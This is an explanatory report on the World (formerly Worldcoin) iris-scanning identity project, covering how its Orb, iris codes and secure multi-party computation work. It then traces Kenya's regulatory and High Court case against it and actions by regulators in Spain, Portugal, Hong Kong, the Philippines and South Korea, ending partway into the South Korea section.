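# Kenya's Worldcoin case and how other countries have regulated the project

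## How World scans irises and why it says AI makes this necessary

World is a digital identity project that scans people's irises to give each living person a single online credential. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Alex Blania co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company that builds the project's scanner and app. The project launched as Worldcoin on 24 July 2023 and became World in 2024. For years it paid people in its own cryptocurrency, WLD, to be scanned. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, writes that the company now talks less about the coin and more about the credential, World ID, which it pitches as a way for people to prove online that they are human.

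Kenya suspended the project in August 2023, within weeks of its launch, and authorities in about ten other places have acted against it since. The project has kept growing, though slowly in recent months. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported that about 17.9 million people had signed up for World ID as of April 2026. In late July, Eightco (2026), a listed company that had just invested in the project, reported that more than 18 million people had been scanned. By then, more than 39 million had joined the network in some form, so over half of its members had never completed a scan.

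### The argument from AI

World argues that AI can now produce a convincing face, voice or conversation for very little money, so one operator can run thousands of accounts that each look like a person. The company has also argued that AI agents, programs that browse and buy on someone's behalf, can keep multiplying while the human population stays finite (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026). A shop that wants to limit purchases therefore has to count people rather than accounts.

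Such a shop needs proof of personhood, which is evidence that an account belongs to a real and unique human, without necessarily identifying that person. A quick check with a phone camera can show that a live human is present, and World offers that as a lesser credential. But preventing one person from opening a thousand accounts means comparing each new user with everyone who signed up earlier. World uses irises for that comparison, and its full credential still requires a visit to the Orb, a spherical device that photographs a person's face and eyes.

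The project made this argument in legal terms in its response to the Bavarian Data Protection Authority, which handled the main European investigation. It claimed an interest in protecting internet services, and through them the public, from fraud, and compared the iris check to biometric locks on secure buildings.

World also cites the engineering firm Arup, where an employee transferred $25.6 million in 2024 after a video call on which every other participant was a deepfake. That case supports only part of the argument. An employer already knows who its staff are, so it needs to confirm that the face on the screen belongs to the colleague, which it can do without a worldwide register of irises. Uniqueness matters more where a service deals with strangers and has to count each person only once, as in ticket sales, free trials or the distribution of WLD itself. Torpey adds that Altman is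 involved in both the problem and the remedy, since OpenAI's video app Sora 2 made realistic fake video easier to produce.

### Who runs what

Tools for Humanity consists of a US parent company and a German subsidiary in Erlangen. The Worldcoin Foundation, a Cayman Islands body now called the World Foundation, took over responsibility for the data on launch day. The foundation describes itself as the independent nonprofit steward of the World protocol, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions*.

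Under data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The two Tools for Humanity companies told the Bavarian Data Protection Authority that they had been joint controllers while they developed and tested the product. The foundation has called itself the controller since 24 July 2023. Since then, Tools for Humanity has worked as its processor and remained a controller only for the app. A Bavarian regulator took the lead because the foundation's only establishment in the European Economic Area is Worldcoin Europe GmbH, a Munich company it owns.

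The people a newcomer meets usually work for Orb operators, independent local firms that explain the project, guide people through the scan and are paid in WLD. Operators consult the project's staff when choosing their sites and opening hours.

### Enrolment, step by step

To enrol, a user first installs World App, which is also a wallet for WLD, on a phone. On first launch, the app creates a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key never leaves the phone, and the public key later becomes the World ID. The app asks the user to confirm that they are at least 18 and to consent to the processing of biometric data. Enrolment stops without this consent. When the Bavarian authority examined the app, it also found an optional second consent, which let the company keep the raw images to improve its product. The company said users who agreed would not have to return to an Orb if it changed its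 algorithm. After the consent step, the app displays a QR code.

The user holds the QR code up to the Orb. Its software first checks that the user is a live person and is not wearing a contact lens with a false iris pattern. High-resolution cameras then photograph the eyes in visible and infrared light.

Next the Orb computes the iris code, a string of zeros and ones. WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of part of the project's older white paper, explains the method. The software passes a Gabor filter, a small wave pattern of a chosen width and direction, over the image of the iris. At each point the filter gives a response with two components, which place it in one of four quadrants on a plane. The software records the quadrant and discards the strength of the response, which changes with the lighting. Two photographs of the same eye therefore yield nearly the same code even if one is darker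 or somewhat blurred.

The Orb signs the code and sends it for the uniqueness check. If the code resembles one already enrolled, the Orb signals an error and the user gets nothing. If not, the system writes the user's public key, but not the iris code, to a blockchain (a public ledger), and the user has a valid World ID. The user's wallet then receives a fixed amount of WLD, with further grants at intervals.

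When the user later visits a website that accepts World ID, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof. This calculation shows that the phone holds the private key to a World ID on the ledger, without revealing which one. The website can then confirm that the user is an enrolled human without receiving a name. But the Bavarian authority found that each use sent the user's IP address to Worldcoin.

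The company has since changed how it handles the photographs. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* quotes it as saying that the Orb now sends the encrypted images to the user's phone and deletes its own copy, and that neither World nor Tools for Humanity ever has access to them.

### Why the check needs a record of everyone

World has to compare each newcomer's iris code with millions of others, because the code alone doesn't show whether its owner has enrolled before. WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service* says this comparison runs on a server because it involves the codes of everyone who enrolled earlier. Face unlock on a phone, by contrast, compares one face with one stored template, which can stay on the phone.

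The system therefore has to keep each person's code, because someone whose code was lost could enrol again, collect a second World ID and claim a second payment. The Bavarian Data Protection Authority gives the example of a website banning a user, which works only as long as the user cannot get a new World ID. The authority uses the term "passive comparison" for storing an enrolled person's code and using it in every later check.

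The software compares two codes by their Hamming distance, the share of positions at which they differ. Identical codes have a distance of 0, and codes from unrelated eyes have a distance of about 0.5. The engineers set a threshold in between, and any pair below it counts as a match.

Two different people's iris codes sometimes fall below the threshold by chance, and the system can't distinguish the newcomer from someone trying to register twice. If p is the probability of such a false match in one comparison and N is the number of codes on file, a new person is wrongly refused with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to p times N while the product is small. If p is one in a billion, the chance of wrongful refusal is about 1% with 10 million codes on file and about 2% with 20 million. At that rate, the expected number of people wrongly refused while the first 10 million register would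 be roughly p times N²/2, or 50,000.

The white paper takes its single-eye error rates from three sources: figures that John Daugman, the inventor of the standard method, published for his own system; a leading algorithm from the Japanese company NEC; and the project's cautious early estimate for outdoor scans. The table applies these rates to a database of 10 million people, assuming that errors in the two eyes are independent.

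| System | False matches per comparison, one eye | Newcomers wrongly refused if a match on either eye counts | Newcomers wrongly refused if both eyes must match | Repeat enrolments missed if both eyes must match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daugman | 1.1 in 10 million | 89% | about 1 in 8 million | 0.03% |
| NEC | 1 in 100 million | 18% | 1 in a billion | 9% |
| Early estimate | 1 in a million | nearly all | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |

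The white paper also concludes that a rule treating a match on either eye as proof of an earlier visit breaks down at a few million users, so a worldwide system must require a match on both. This lets more repeat visitors through, because a bad reading of one eye is enough to hide an earlier visit. That risk does not grow with the database, since a repeat visitor can be caught only by a match with their own earlier scan. The project claimed that its own algorithm roughly matched Daugman's figures in everyday conditions.

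Evidence from outside the project is more favourable to iris recognition. *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons* (2005), a University of Cambridge technical report, compared every possible pair among 632,500 iris images from a border-control programme in the Middle East. With reasonable thresholds, the false-match rate was below one in 200 billion. At that rate, a newcomer checked against 10 million codes would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of a false match, even with one eye. Much of the gap between these figures and the project's is due to the threshold, because a stricter one produces fewer false matches but misses more repeat visits.

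### From whole codes to shares

Until mid-May 2024, the project kept its iris codes whole in one central database. On 15 May, the Worldcoin Foundation announced that it had moved them to a secure multi-party computation (SMPC) system and deleted the old system. In a later letter to the Bavarian authority, it dated the change to 8 May. SMPC lets several parties calculate a result together without any of them holding all the data.

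A simplified example shows how two parties can compare a new code with a stored one without putting the stored code back together. Suppose the stored code is 1-0-1. The software gives one party the random numbers 37, 52 and 80, and gives the other 64, 48 and 21. Each pair adds up to a digit of the code once the hundreds are dropped. For example, 37 and 64 make 101, which leaves 1. Neither list reveals anything about the code by itself. If a newcomer has the code 0-0-0, the distance between the two codes is the number of ones in the stored code. The first party adds up its list and gets 169, which leaves 69, and the second gets 133, which leaves 33. Together these make 102, which leaves 2, the number of places where the codes differ.

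In the first version of World's system, Tools for Humanity's German company and Worldcoin Europe each held one share of every code. According to the Bavarian Data Protection Authority, Tools for Humanity received a new person's complete code, calculated a partial distance to each of its shares, and sent the code to Worldcoin Europe. Worldcoin Europe did the same with its own shares and returned the results. Tools for Humanity then added the two sets of results together to learn whether the person had already enrolled. If not, the software split the new code and each company stored its share.

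The shares protected stored codes only against someone who obtained just one of the two databases. Both companies still saw every new code whole. Anyone who merged the databases could restore all the stored codes, and both parties ran their calculations on Amazon's cloud. The foundation pointed to contracts that penalise merging. The system could also still recognise an eye that had been scanned before, which is what the project built it to do. The foundation and the regulators disagree on whether the shares are still personal data.

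Later versions closed some of these gaps. Least Authority's *World* (2024), a security audit that ended in November 2024, covered a second version with three parties. *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) had described how three parties could hide the newcomer's code as well as the stored ones, at up to 4.29 billion comparisons per second. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) describes a 2025 successor that needs neither a whole iris code nor a readable distance. According to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*, its operators are the blockchain company Nethermind and groups at three universities, in Erlangen-Nuremberg, South Korea and Berkeley. Neither the foundation nor Tools for Humanity runs any part of it. That answers the complaint that the project's own companies held all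 the pieces, though scanning the same eye again still produces a match.

### The legal terms

Most of the terms used in the disputes come from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Personal data is any information about an identified or identifiable person. Biometric data comes from the technical processing of bodily features and makes it possible to single a person out. The GDPR forbids using biometric data to uniquely identify people unless an exception applies. The relevant exception here is explicit consent.

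Consent is valid only if a person gives it freely, for a specific purpose and with adequate information, and can withdraw it later. For ordinary personal data, a controller has other options, such as showing a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the person concerned. On its form, Worldcoin asked for consent to create a newcomer's code and check it against the database, but relied on legitimate interest to keep the code and compare later arrivals with it.

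A controller that plans high-risk processing must first write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a study of the risks to the people concerned and how to prevent them. People also have a right to erasure, which requires a controller to delete their data in certain cases, such as when they withdraw the consent it relied on. World's design conflicts with that right, because a person whose iris code is deleted can enrol again. In the version that the Bavarian authority first examined, the app listed the iris code among the data users could not delete. The foundation argued that a system based on consent would "fatally defeat the purpose" of World ID.

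## Kenya's case from the first inquiry to the deletion of the data

Kenya's dispute with the project began more than a year before the public launch. The Data Protection Act of 2019, Kenya's counterpart to the GDPR, set up the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) to enforce it. Tools for Humanity started scanning people in Nairobi in May 2021 in a field test. According to *Five Things to Learn from Kenya's Inquiry into Worldcoin's Activities* (Mureithi, 2024), the ODPC learned of the scanning only in 2022, when BuzzFeed approached it for a story. The High Court of Kenya's judgment in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), which found the data collection unlawful, is the fullest record of what followed.

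On 19 April 2022, the ODPC wrote to the US company to ask about its legal basis for collecting the data and its safeguards. The company's lawyers sent a DPIA on 17 June. After reviewing it, the ODPC questioned the legal basis and the consent for sending data abroad. On 23 June, it directed the company to restrict its processing of data about people in Kenya. The company replied in July that it had stopped all scans but would not block the app or the operators' portal, because it considered a 60-day delay disproportionate.

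The company had also cited several legal grounds at once. On 5 September, the ODPC answered that Kenyan law allows one ground per processing activity, and that a company cannot rely on legal obligations it only expects to have. It also rejected legitimate interest as a ground, since less intrusive methods could achieve the same aim. On 14 September, the company's lawyers said by email that their clients would go ahead with the processing. The next day, the ODPC issued the German company a certificate of registration as a data controller, valid for 24 months. The US company received its certificate in April 2023.

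Justice Roselyne Aburili, who wrote the 2025 judgment, called the email "utter defiance". Yet she said the restriction lasted until either 60 days had passed or the company had shown a lawful basis, and the 60 days were over by 14 September. The High Court of Kenya's ruling in a separate case, *Office of the Data Protection Commissioner v Tools for Humanity Corporation* (2024), quotes the direction with the words "whichever is later". Under that wording, the restriction still applied because the ODPC had not accepted any of the company's grounds.

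### What the registration meant

Section 18 of the Act requires controllers and processors to register before they handle personal data, but registration does not settle whether the handling is lawful. The ODPC could therefore register the company while maintaining that it had no right to scan anyone. Immaculate Kassait, the data commissioner, told MPs that the registration certificate did not authorise the company's processing, allAfrica reported. The ICT lecturer John Walubengo explains that the ODPC issues these certificates after preliminary checks, and that a company needs a separate registration to do business in Kenya.

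Justice Kanyi Kimondo, who gave the 2024 ruling, thought this was no excuse. He wrote that the ODPC had issued the certificate without proper diligence, that the certificate became the foundation for collecting the data, and that its later cancellation was a "poor stratagem" to cover up negligence. The first criticism is hard to answer, since the ODPC had set out its doubts in June and already had the lawyers' email. But the certificate cannot have been the foundation for all the scanning, which began about 15 months before either company applied for one.

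Part of the government also seems to have missed the distinction. As late as 2 August 2023, the ICT minister, Eliud Owalo, said on television that Worldcoin was acting within the data protection law, according to Nation's *MPs censure CS Eliud Owalo over misleading report on Worldcoin*. He later denied saying this.

### The launch and the suspension

In May 2023, ODPC staff made spot checks in shopping malls and at a conference, and concluded that the company still had no valid ground. On 30 May, the office ordered both Tools for Humanity companies to stop collecting sensitive data immediately and to prove within 14 days that people had given valid consent. The scanning continued, and on 16 June the US company replied that facial images were not sensitive data and that its contract with users gave it a lawful basis. It added that Orb operators were not processors because they had no access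 to the data.

The worldwide launch in July drew large crowds to the Kenyatta International Convention Centre in Nairobi. Each person scanned received 25 WLD, which the ODPC later valued at about 7,000 shillings, or $45. Kagonye (2026), in *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans*, puts it at about 8,200 shillings. Kimondo cited a price of 180 shillings per token, which would make the reward worth 4,500 shillings. The token's price fluctuated, so the value of the reward depended on when a person sold it.

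Alex Blania told MPs that about 350,000 Kenyans had registered by the time of the suspension, Nation reported. A cybercrime official told them that this was the highest number among the 34 countries where the project had operated, according to allAfrica. Viral Tea's *Revealed*, a weaker source, reports that the company gave a total of 635,000 but had verified only slightly more than 300,000 of them. If that is right, the larger figure probably includes people who installed the app but never reached an Orb, and the number of Kenyans scanned would then be between 300,000 and 350,000.

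On 2 August 2023, Kenya became the first country to suspend the project (Fortune, 2023). Press accounts disagree about who issued the suspension. Kagonye attributes it to the ODPC, while Mureithi and Walubengo attribute it to the interior ministry. The ministry shut down the whole operation and seized the Orbs. The ODPC told the company on 2 August that the May order still stood and that the company must immediately stop processing all personal data. The commissioner's powers cover only the handling of data, as Walubengo points out, so the general suspension came from the ministry.

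### The two inquiries

A team from the ODPC, the Communications Authority, the central bank, the ICT ministry and the national cybercrime committee then investigated. It found that some Worldcoin staff had installed the app on people's phones, accepted the terms on their behalf and scanned their irises without adequately telling them why. The team could not be certain where the data was.

On 5 September, the ODPC cancelled both certificates based on the team's report. Kassait told MPs that the company had ignored orders to stop, had given inconsistent accounts of where it kept the data, and had no DPIA for the second phase of its project. Thomas Scott, the company's chief legal officer, objected that the ODPC had not followed the normal process or the facts.

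On 6 September, the ODPC followed up with an enforcement notice requiring the companies to simplify their consent process, keep operators from handling users' phones and obtain informed consent before storing a user's images. They also needed a way to obtain explicit consent for transferring data abroad.

The ODPC also found that the Worldcoin Foundation had broken the law by collecting data without registering, according to JURIST's *Office of Data Protection Commissioner finds WorldCoin violated data protection regulations* (2023). The foundation had taken over the data in late July, so during the busiest days of scanning, the certificates belonged to companies that no longer claimed to control the data. The foundation argued in its defence that it had applied for registration in July, but by its own account it had applied as a processor, even though it has called itself the controller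 since launch day.

In September 2023, a committee of MPs chaired by Gabriel Tongoyo reported that the two Tools for Humanity companies had violated laws on data protection, consumer protection and cybercrime, and were not in Kenya's register of companies. It also said that Worldcoin's actions "constituted acts of espionage and a threat to statehood". Nation's account of the report gives no evidence of spying, and nothing in the later court rulings supports the accusation. Kimondo wrote that he had no cause to doubt the company's promise never to sell the data.

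The MPs asked for a police investigation, rules on cryptocurrency and wider discretion for the ODPC to impose fines. They also wanted foreign companies to prove that they had registered with local regulators before they could become data controllers. Mureithi asked the committee's chairman in 2024 what had become of the report, but had not received an answer by the time the article was published.

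### Preserving the data and closing the criminal file

During these inquiries, the ODPC asked the High Court to secure the data as evidence. On 14 August 2023, Justice Sifuna barred the companies from collecting more data and from "in any way dealing with the already collected data" until the hearing.

JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023) reported that the judge also ordered the companies to destroy everything they had collected. Neither the 2024 ruling nor the 2025 judgment records such an order, and it would have contradicted Sifuna's order. JURIST may have reported a request as an order. Its later article also conflicts with the rulings. It mentions preservation orders in September 2023, but Kimondo issued the preservation order on 25 January 2024.

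Kimondo ordered the companies to preserve everything they had collected from people in Kenya between 19 April 2022 and 8 August 2023. The companies had opposed the order, arguing that the investigation was over, they had left Kenya and the data was in no danger. Kimondo was more concerned that the data was already out of the regulator's reach. Scott had written to the ODPC that the foundation kept the iris codes in the United States and the face and iris images in Italy or South Africa.

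He also doubted that people had given fully informed consent, partly because of the free tokens. A representative of Sense Marketing, a firm that recruited people in malls, told the court that the firm had understood that the Orb stored nothing and that all scans were deleted after verification. But the project kept the iris code of everyone who enrolled, and if the recruiters did not know this, they could hardly have told the public.

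In 2024, Renson Ingonga, the director of public prosecutions, closed the criminal investigation with no further action, and in June Tools for Humanity announced that it would resume work in Kenya, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Declares Worldcoin’s Activities Illegal, Orders Biometric Data Deletion*. But the prosecutor's decision did not restore the cancelled certificates, and a second case was still before the High Court.

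### Who could sue, and whom they could sue

Five organisations had brought that case in August 2023, among them the Katiba Institute, which campaigns on constitutional rights, and the Law Society of Kenya. They asked for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a decision was lawful. They named five private respondents: the two Tools for Humanity companies, the foundation, World Assets Limited of the British Virgin Islands, and Platinum De Plus, a Kenyan Orb operator. They also named four public bodies, including the data commissioner, who supported most of their case.

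The companies objected that none of the five organisations had been scanned, and that the organisations should have complained to the ODPC before going to court. Aburili rejected both objections. Under section 56 of the Act, only a data subject, the living person whose data is at issue, may complain to the commissioner, so the organisations could not have done so. The constitution also allows anyone to sue in the public interest when a right is at stake. Aburili did not respond to the companies' further argument that the organisations could have asked the commissioner to investigate on her own initiative. This mattered little in practice, since the ODPC had opened an investigation three weeks before the organisations sued.

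Platinum De Plus argued that judicial review applies only to public bodies. Aburili answered that Kenya's Bill of Rights binds private persons too, and that the constitution lets the High Court grant judicial review orders when someone violates those rights. A private company in Kenya can therefore face judicial review if it infringes a constitutional right, in this case the right to privacy under article 31.

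### The findings and the companies' answers

Aburili largely accepted the ODPC's evidence. She found that the companies had started collecting data before they registered, had no recognised legal basis for doing so and had continued despite orders to stop. She examined some of their defences much more closely than others.

Aburili dealt with the DPIA in a single sentence, saying that clear evidence showed the companies had failed to conduct one. The companies had told the court that they filed a DPIA in June 2022 and updated it in September 2023, and that the organisations had identified no flaw in it. The ODPC's evidence confirms that it received the June document, but the ODPC complained that the assessment was inadequate. Aburili did not discuss the document or explain what was wrong with it. She could have reached the same result on timing alone, because the Act requires a DPIA before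 high-risk processing starts, and by June 2022 the company had been scanning Kenyans for a year.

On payment, the companies answered that people had taken part voluntarily and with full information, and denied exchanging any fiat currency (state-issued money) for data. Aburili reasoned that tokens could be an "irresistible incentive", especially for vulnerable people who knew nothing of their privacy rights. They might agree to a scan just to get the reward, which in her view showed that they had not consented freely. She added that even people who understood the offer might not grasp the long-term risks of handing over biometric data, and she found no evidence that the company had addressed those risks. She concluded that the company had used the tokens to lure "desperate and poor Kenyans".

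Aburili drew a conclusion about everyone who was scanned from what people might have felt, without citing testimony from any of them. She also didn't answer the point about ordinary money, although it was weak because users could sell their tokens. Her finding is better supported where it relies on the conduct of the operators, who earned a commission for each person they enrolled. If an operator accepted the terms on someone's behalf, that person had not consented, whether or not there was a reward.

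Aburili also left some doubt about whether payment always invalidates consent. At one point she wrote that incentives could undermine consent if a company used them "without adequate transparency". That suggests a clearly explained payment might be acceptable, but her order contains no such exception.

The finding on bundled consent has the clearest documentary support. The ODPC had presented a Worldcoin form on which a person agreed once to several uses of their data, including comparing identifiers, training AI models on iris images and training staff, and to transfers to countries including the United States, India and Japan. Kenyan regulations require specific consent for each processing operation, so a person must be able to accept the uniqueness check and refuse the AI training. Aburili recorded no answer from the companies on this point beyond their general claim that consent was informed.

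She also found the transfers abroad unlawful. She read the Act as allowing a company to send personal data only to a country whose protection the commissioner has found adequate, and she saw no evidence that the companies had met this requirement. Her summary of their case contains no specific defence of the transfers.

The last finding concerned the Orb. Communications equipment needs technical approval, known as type approval, before anyone may use it in Kenya. The companies said the Orb did not need approval and that no guidelines required it. The Communications Authority replied that it had never received an application and that using the device without approval was illegal. Aburili accepted this without explaining why an iris scanner counts as communications equipment, even though the authority had told her it was still reviewing the device.

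### The orders

Aburili made three orders against the five companies on 5 May 2025:

- **Prohibition.** The companies and their agents may not collect, process or transfer biometric data gathered in Kenya with the Orb without an adequate DPIA, or with consent induced by cryptocurrency. The foundation, World Assets and Platinum De Plus may not do so without registering either.
- **Certiorari.** The court quashed Worldcoin's decision to collect, process or transfer such data without an adequate DPIA and with consent induced by cryptocurrency.
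- **Mandamus.** Within seven days, the companies had to permanently erase and destroy the biometric data they had collected from people in Kenya with the Orb, under the data commissioner's supervision.

The prohibition would allow the project to return if it carried out a proper DPIA, registered, did not reward people with tokens for being scanned, and met the Act's other requirements.

Aburili declined to cancel the Tools for Humanity certificates because the ODPC had already done so. She also declined to order the government to issue guidelines on the commercial use of personal data. The Act provides for such guidelines, but she accepted that the ODPC was working on the matter and that the Act needed amending. Each side paid its own costs, and the orders included no fine or compensation for the people scanned.

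### The deletion

The seven days ran out on 12 May 2025. According to Kagonye, Kassait told a parliamentary committee that month that her office was in contact with the company about the deletion. The ODPC did not publicly confirm the deletion until 20 January 2026, when it announced in a notice that the company had deleted "all biometric data previously collected from Kenyan citizens".

The ODPC reached this conclusion after a compliance audit, according to Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026). TV47's *Worldcoin deletes biometric data collected from Kenyans in 2023* adds that the office said it oversaw the process but did not disclose how many people or how much data it involved. Neither outlet describes what the auditors checked. The foundation had moved its iris codes into SMPC shares in May 2024 and disputes that such shares are personal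 data, so the published wording does not make clear whether the company also deleted the shares.

The Katiba Institute welcomed the deletion, and a case digest by MZIZI Africa lists no appeal against the judgment. Capital Business reports that the project has expressed interest in returning to Kenya under a revised framework, and the ODPC has replied that any new processing must comply strictly with the law. Kassait's successor will probably decide whether it does. Kassait took office in November 2020, and the Act limits a commissioner to a single six-year term, so hers ended in November 2026.

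## How authorities in other countries stopped the scans

About seven months after Kenya suspended the project, Spain became the first European Union country to halt it. Authorities in nine other places followed, using powers that ranged from an emergency clause in the GDPR to a registration rule for websites. Some ordered permanent closure or data deletion, while South Korea imposed a fine and allowed the scanning to continue.

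### Emergency halts in Spain and Portugal

A company that works in several EU countries normally deals with one lead authority, the regulator where it has its main European establishment. The lead authority investigates, then agrees a decision with the other regulators concerned. Bavaria's regulator led the Worldcoin inquiry, so Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, would ordinarily have waited for its decision.

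Under Article 66 of the GDPR, a regulator that believes it must act urgently to protect people's rights may impose provisional measures without going through the joint procedure. These measures apply only on its own territory and last at most three months. The regulator must explain them without delay to the other authorities concerned, the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board, where EU regulators settle common positions.

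The AEPD announced on 6 March 2024 that it had used this power (*The Agency orders a precautionary measure*, 2024). *La Audiencia Nacional avala la medida cautelar*, a case note by Boldova Marzo (2024), dates the decision to 26 February and puts the number of people scanned in Spain at about 400,000. The AEPD's order, *Acuerdo de adopción de medida provisional*, required the German arm of Tools for Humanity to stop collecting and processing iris, eye and face data immediately. The company also had to block the data it already held, which in Spain means locking it away rather than erasing it, and report within 72 hours that it had complied.

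Several people had complained to the AEPD that the project was scanning minors and that users could not tell they were handing over biometric data. When users tried to withdraw consent, the company told them to delete the app. One complainant had tried to use an online deletion form, but it required a code sent by mail, which always arrived after it had expired.

The AEPD provisionally concluded that consent was neither informed nor free. It considered consent not free because people had no way to withdraw it. It mentioned the payment as a fact but did not base its conclusion on it. It added that the company had not shown that the scans were necessary or that no alternative without biometric data would work.

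To justify the urgency, the agency cited the sensitivity of the data, the involvement of children, the number of people affected and the "social alarm" visible in newspapers and on television. Social alarm is the weakest of these reasons, since news coverage is evidence that people were worried but not that anyone was about to be harmed. The complaints about children are a stronger reason, because a child's iris pattern is as permanent as an adult's and the company was still scanning.

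Tools for Humanity asked Spain's National Court (Audiencia Nacional) to suspend the order at once. It argued that the halt would cause irreparable damage in Spain and worldwide, and that only the Bavarian authority could act. According to Boldova Marzo, it also argued that this authority knew about the project and had neither taken measures nor opened proceedings to penalise it. The court refused on 11 March, reasoning that the company's losses were financial, so it could claim compensation if it later won (Audiencia Nacional, 2024). The order was also temporary, and the court put the protection of personal data ahead of what it called an essentially economic interest.

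The company also feared losing ground to competitors. According to Boldova Marzo, who agrees with the ruling, the judges answered that the AEPD would stop any rival that did the same thing. The court accepted the AEPD's jurisdiction only for the emergency request and left the rest of that question for the main case. It relied on the AEPD's order for its account of the facts. The ruling therefore decided who should bear the risk while the case continued, and did not establish that the scans were illegal.

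As the three months ran out, the AEPD reported in *Worldcoin commits to stop its activity in Spain* (2024) that the company had made a legally binding promise not to resume in Spain until the end of 2024 or, if applicable, until Bavaria adopted a final decision. The company had also announced age checks and a way for users to delete their iris codes. The promise gave the AEPD a longer halt than it could impose alone under Article 66. For urgent final measures, it would have had to turn to the European Data Protection Board.

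On 25 March 2024, less than three weeks after the Spanish announcement, Portugal's data protection commission, the CNPD, ordered a 90-day halt to the collection of iris, eye and face data, as Digital Policy Alert's *Portugal* records. The project had 24 hours to comply, according to Payment Expert (2024). The CNPD had received reports that the project scanned minors without their parents' permission, and that users could not delete their data or revoke consent. It was also reacting to the project's rapid growth, as the number of places with an Orb had almost doubled in six months, according to Biometric Update's *Portugal orders Worldcoin to stop collecting iris biometrics for 90 days*.

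More than 300,000 people in Portugal, or roughly one resident in 35, had provided biometric data. The country's data protection authority, the CNPD, took that figure from news reports, according to International Business Times' *Portugal Orders Sam Altman-Backed Worldcoin To Stop Collecting Biometric Data*. Sources differ on which organization the CNPD ordered to stop collecting the data. Digital Policy Alert names Tools for Humanity, while DataGuidance's *Portugal* names the Worldcoin Foundation.

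The CNPD had said the halt would last until it finished its investigation and issued a final decision. The 90 days ended in late June, and on 9 July the CNPD recognised Bavaria's regulator as the lead authority instead of issuing that decision, DataGuidance reports. In both countries, the national regulator stopped the scans quickly but left Bavaria's regulator to decide whether they were legal.

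### Hong Kong and the Philippines on whether the scans were needed

Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, Ada Chung, could act without waiting for a lead authority. Her office, the PCPD, made ten covert visits to six scanning sites in December 2023 and January 2024, then entered all six with court warrants on 31 January. After two rounds of questions to the project, she published her findings on 22 May in *The Operation of the Worldcoin Project in Hong Kong*. The project confirmed that it had scanned 8,302 people there.

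On its covert visits, the PCPD saw how people came to consent. The privacy notice and the biometric consent form were not available in Chinese. The operators did not explain the documents, mention the risks, answer questions or check that participants were at least 18. Chung found that people in these conditions could not make an informed choice or give real consent. The project later supplied a Chinese privacy notice, but she said there was not yet any proof that it was adequate.

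She also held that the face and iris images were unnecessary and excessive, because an operator standing next to a participant could already see that the participant was human. An operator can see that, but not whether the person has already enrolled at another site, which is what the project's uniqueness check is for. Chung referred to less intrusive ways of verifying people but didn't name one that would detect repeat enrolments.

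Her finding on retention is stronger, because the project could keep images for up to ten years to train the AI models it used for verification, and the uniqueness check does not need the images once the Orb has computed a code. When the Bavarian authority examined the app, users could refuse this storage. The Hong Kong findings do not show how many of the 8,302 people agreed to it.

The PCPD also noticed that the project gave people no way to report a false match, even though the consent form warned that the system might mistake them for someone who had already signed up. Chung found that this breached their right to have their data corrected.

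Hong Kong's privacy commissioner served an enforcement notice on the Worldcoin Foundation, ordering it to stop scanning and collecting iris and face images in the city. The foundation replied that it was "disappointed by the views recently released" by the city's regulators, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin ordered to stop operating in Hong Kong*.

The Philippine regulator, the National Privacy Commission (NPC), reached a similar view on whether iris scans were necessary 16 months later. Digital Policy Alert records that the NPC opened an inquiry on 6 February 2025 and issued a cease-and-desist order against Tools for Humanity on 23 September. BitPinas' *Why the NPC Ordered World to Stop Iris Scans in PH* summarises the 66-page order. The NPC, too, argued that a person's presence at the scanning site could show they were not a bot, and its argument has the same gap.

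The NPC had user testimony about payment, which Kenya's High Court lacked. In one of several sworn statements, a user said that the promise of money was the only reason for registering. A few statements cannot represent every user, but they show that the incentive worked as the regulator feared. The NPC also found that people received a technical 29-page privacy notice immediately before the scan, too late to read it properly.

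The commission did not believe the company's claim that the Orb deleted biometric data within seconds, because the company had supplied no technical proof. It also found that this claim contradicted a consent form that mentioned keeping "Image Data" for up to ten years. Both could be true if the longer period applied only to people who agreed to extra storage, as it did in Europe, but a user who had just received 29 pages of terms might well have missed the difference.

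The order took effect immediately and required Tools for Humanity to stop scanning, remove World App from Philippine app stores and stop transferring data it had already collected. The NPC justified the immediate effect by citing the risk of "grave and irreparable injury", because people can't replace a stolen iris pattern as they would a password. Its other grounds included undue influence, lack of transparency and excessive data collection, according to a statement quoted in BusinessWorld's *Tools for Humanity asked to stop operations*.

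Ryuji Wolf, who represents World's local operator, called the order a "surprising reversal" after a change in the commission's leadership. He said the project had worked closely with regulators and did not store biometric data. The claim about storage depends on whether fragments of an iris code count as biometric data. The project said it would ask the commission to reconsider, according to Biometric Update's *World to appeal Philippine order to stop collecting biometric data*.

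### South Korea's fine

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) began investigating in February 2024, after media reports that Worldcoin was collecting biometric data without valid consent. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Collection and Use of 'Sensitive Information' Iris Codes* (2024), 93,463 people in the country had installed the app and 29,991 of them, fewer than a third, had their irises scanned. Regulators who count registrations may therefore greatly overstate the number of scans.

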